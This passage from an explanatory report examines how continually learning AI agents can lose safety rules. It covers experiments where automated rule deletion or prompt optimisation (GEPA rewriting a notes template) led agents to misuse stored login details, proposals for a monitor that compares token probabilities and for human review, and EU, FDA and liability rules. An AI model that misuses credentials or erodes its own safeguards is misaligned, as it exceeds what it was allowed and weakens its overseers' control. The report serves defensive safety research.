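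An agent can also become less safe by losing instructions. In *Masked Erosion*, Liu and Long (2026) studied an agent with four overlapping written rules against using another person's login details. Either of two rules was enough on its own, so the agent could lose one and still behave well, and tests of its behaviour could not detect that it had lost its backup.

Researchers repeatedly proposed deleting one of a model's rules and used different checks to decide whether to delete it, with six runs per check. They then gave the surviving rules to a weaker model, Qwen3-30B, which relied on different rules than the original model did.

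| The check accepts a change if | Runs that ended unprotected | Misuse with the weaker model |
|---|---|---|
| The agent solves more tasks | 5 of 6 | 48% |
| It solves more tasks, with no new harm in 120 extra tests | 0 of 6 | 21% |
| It solves more tasks and stays safe if any one remaining rule is removed | 0 of 6 | 4% |
| The gain in solved tasks is statistically significant | 0 of 6 | 0.4% |

The significance test worked well here because deleting a rule brought almost no real gain. In a second setting, some safety rules made the agent less successful, so deleting them was a real improvement on the test's measure, and more thorough testing led to worse protection. At one level of reduced success, all six runs stayed protected when each check used 20 tasks, but all six lost their protection when each check used 40, because the larger test could detect the smaller gain from deleting a rule.

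Because So and colleagues planted most of these deletions themselves, the results don't show how often deployed agents lose their safeguards. Strong models also avoided the harms in several other tests without needing the rules. But the results are a good reason to keep safety rules where the agent can't change them, and to test again whenever a company changes the underlying model.

### Safer ways to keep learning

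Subramani and colleagues recommend that agents store as much as possible of what they learn as text that people can edit. A method introduced by Biddulph and Carroll in 2026 uses a second model to read an agent's attempts and their scores, then write better standing instructions for the agent, so people can read the strategies the agent has learned. But a single prompt can't hold everything, and the method doesn't perform as well as training the weights. Developers might therefore store the lessons that matter most for safety as text and train the rest into the weights.

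It is hard to know which lessons those are. In another test, So and colleagues ran GEPA, an existing program that automatically improves an agent's instructions. GEPA didn't change a word of the rules about login details. But in two of three runs, it rewrote the template for the agent's notes so that the notes told the agent to log in with the stored details. A reviewer who looked only at the safety rules would have missed this change. The original model still obeyed the rules. The weaker model misused login details in 2 of 40 tests with one rewritten version and 5 of 40 with the other, but in none of 80 with the original instructions.

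Subramani and colleagues also discuss running the released model, which has been tested, beside the updated one. Software would compare the probabilities the two models give to each next word and add up the differences. Once the total passed a threshold, the released model would take over. This would limit how far a whole answer could depart from the released model, though a small departure could still do serious harm. The researchers are unsure whether the idea is among the most promising.

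Another proposal for models whose weights keep changing is to repeat character training every day. Each round is an update, so it needs the same check as any other, and it may restore only the behaviour it trains. In the one attempt described earlier, safety training after self-training recovered only part of what the model had lost, so developers can't assume that a short session would be enough.

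Several proposals also require a person's approval. Fan and colleagues write that a person should confirm every new version that a model makes of itself, after tests of its safety as well as its ability. Their experiments tested the edits for accuracy on mathematics but not for safety. In the repair experiment, they didn't block the model's code from opening the file with the undamaged weights. They checked afterwards and found that it hadn't opened the file, but a developer who has to rely on the check should block such access in advance. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* is stricter and recommends that systems in commercial use not modify their own weights at all. For skills, it recommends testing in an isolated environment, followed by human review.

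Review takes time, though. SimSkill, the traffic-simulation agent, added or revised about 550 entries in 80 hours of practice, or about seven an hour. At ten minutes per entry, one reviewer could check only six an hour, slightly too few to keep up with a single agent. Companies would have to reserve human approval for changes with wide effects, but the bank-account example shows that a dangerous change can look minor.

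### The cost of restraint

The main objection to all these limits is that a company whose agents learn under restrictions may lose to one whose agents learn freely. Results from So and colleagues give some idea of how far it could fall behind. Their significance test accepted a real improvement of 7.5 percentage points in only 8% of attempts, while a check that accepted any higher score did so in 96%. A company using the significance test would need about twelve attempts, on average, to get a gain that its rival would usually get on the first.

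Other limits reduce performance less. In four runs where a model could rewrite everything except the safety rules, the agents solved more tasks than in any other runs with free rewriting. In the setting where safety rules lowered task success, protecting only the most important rule reduced success by 5 points, while requiring the agent to stay safe after losing any one rule reduced it by 35. A company could therefore protect its essential rules and run larger tests on everything else, which should let more real improvements through without rewarding the agent for deleting those rules.

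Early choices may also favour readable memory. Once companies have built tools for searching, sharing and correcting text memories, they will switch to a system that learns in its weights only if it is much better. But if Byrnes is right that mastering whole new fields requires changes to the weights, readable memory's advantage will be weakest in research, where the gains from learning may be largest. A developer might sell restricted agents and use unrestricted ones internally, where outsiders have the least chance to check them. Voluntary limits therefore seem realistic for office assistants but much less so for research systems, where binding rules would matter most.

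### Laws for products that keep changing

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has rules for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, that keep learning after sale. The provider, usually the developer, must assess such a system before selling it and again after a "substantial modification". Article 3 defines this as a change that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment and that either affects whether the system meets the Act's requirements or alters its intended purpose.

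Article 43 makes an exception for learning systems. A change is not a substantial modification if the provider specified it in advance and documented it in the first assessment. For example, a hiring tool could adjust how much a typing test counts, within a documented range, without a new assessment. It would need one if it began to rank applicants by a factor outside the plan and this affected its compliance. Article 15 also requires developers to reduce the risk that a system learns from its own biased outputs.

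These duties do not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amending law moved them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a similar arrangement for medical devices, called a predetermined change control plan. A manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, their benefits and risks, and how it will develop and test them. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. An early example is Caption Guidance, software that helps medical staff take ultrasound images of the heart. The FDA authorised it in February 2020 together with a plan for future changes.

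Plans like these suit a device with one purpose and measurable accuracy. They would work much less well for CodeBot, the coding assistant that learns from its users' reactions, because its developer can't list in advance everything that users might teach it.

### When developers have to test again

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the safety frameworks of twelve AI companies as they stood in December 2025. The frameworks use several triggers for new tests:

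- **A new version or feature.** OpenAI's covers significant changes to how people can use a model, such as letting customers train it further. Amazon's requires new tests before major updates.
- **A jump in ability.** Google DeepMind's requires a new risk assessment when a later version has meaningful new capabilities. Naver's requires an early test if performance rises sixfold.
- **The calendar.** Naver's otherwise requires tests every three months, and Microsoft's at least every six. Anthropic's policy at the time counted six months of accumulated improvements as a trigger, but the company has since replaced that policy.

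California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a risk assessment when they release a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of one. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls for lighter tests at set points throughout a model's life.

The security firm's assistant described earlier learned over six months to combine known weaknesses into working break-ins, although the developer had released no new version. OpenAI's rule might require a test when the company first switched on lasting memory, but probably not when this copy crossed a dangerous threshold months later. A calendar trigger would lead to another test, but most likely of the developer's standard model, not the firm's copy.

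Regulators could respond by examining individual copies. In *When AI Models Can Continually Learn*, the legal scholar Wilf-Townsend (2025) warns that doing so continuously could raise serious privacy concerns. He describes an alternative: regulating how developers let their models change. This would need far fewer inspections, because one developer's update check can cover millions of copies.

### Why compute thresholds can miss a small learner

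Some laws use the amount of computation in a model's training to determine which models need the closest attention. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than $10^{25}$ operations poses systemic risk, and SB 53 covers models trained with more than $10^{26}$. As Wilf-Townsend points out, these thresholds become a less reliable guide to a model's abilities if the model keeps learning while in use.

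Counting the computation used in later learning would hardly help. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for every token, so a one-billion-weight model trained on three trillion tokens uses about $1.8 \times 10^{22}$ operations. If it then trained on 40,000 tokens of a company's work every day for a year, it would use about $9 \times 10^{16}$ more, an increase of 0.0005%. The model might learn a dangerous specialist skill from that work without getting measurably closer to either threshold.

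A column in Mint by a partner at the Indian law firm Trilegal illustrates how fast a small model can improve with an experiment on SEAL, the method in which a model writes its own training material. A one-billion-weight model went from solving none of a set of puzzles to solving over 70%. The researchers had chosen puzzles that a model of this size could learn to solve, so the result doesn't show that small models can learn every task. Large models are still more likely to be dangerous at release, so compute thresholds remain useful for finding those that are. Finding a small model that has become dangerous through learning would require testing what it can do.

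### Who is liable when several people shaped the system

Wilf-Townsend imagines a developer that trains its model not to discriminate by race. A software company adapts the model for insurers, and over months of use an insurance agent unintentionally teaches the model to discriminate against clients. The agent caused the change but had little ability to foresee or detect it. The developer knows most about such risks but did not control what the model learned. The software company chose to put a learning system into a business where discrimination is a known danger.

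The column in Mint argues that AI developers should not be liable for what customers teach a model, provided the developers have built safeguards that can survive further learning. It compares them to electricity companies, which are not responsible for the wiring beyond the meter. The column says whoever deploys the model should be strictly liable, meaning liable for any resulting harm regardless of the precautions they took.

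This would make businesses careful about adopting such systems. But unlike electricity, these systems change with the way customers use them, and an insurance agent can't inspect a model's weights the way an electrician can inspect wiring. The developer decides whether updates are limited, readable and reversible. If its liability ended once the customer began using the system, as an electricity supplier's ends at the meter, it would have less reason to spend money on those protections after release.

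European law already divides responsibility to some extent. Under Article 25 of the AI Act, a company takes on the provider's duties if it substantially modifies a high-risk system or puts a general system to a high-risk use. That could apply to the software company in Wilf-Townsend's example if its product sets prices for life or health insurance. The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products sold after 9 December 2026, including software. When a court decides whether a product was defective, it must consider the effect of its ability to keep learning. If several companies are liable for the same damage, the victim can claim the full amount from any of them. But the directive covers injury, damage to property and lost data, so clients who suffered discrimination would have to rely on other laws.

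It would be fairer to make each party liable for what it could control than to draw a single line. The developer would be liable for the update mechanism and its safeguards, the software company for testing and monitoring the model in insurance, and the agent for deliberate misuse or ignoring warnings. A court could apply this rule only if it could find out which update introduced the discrimination, what experience led to that update, and who approved it. The version records from the update check would contain this information, so the law could require developers to keep them.
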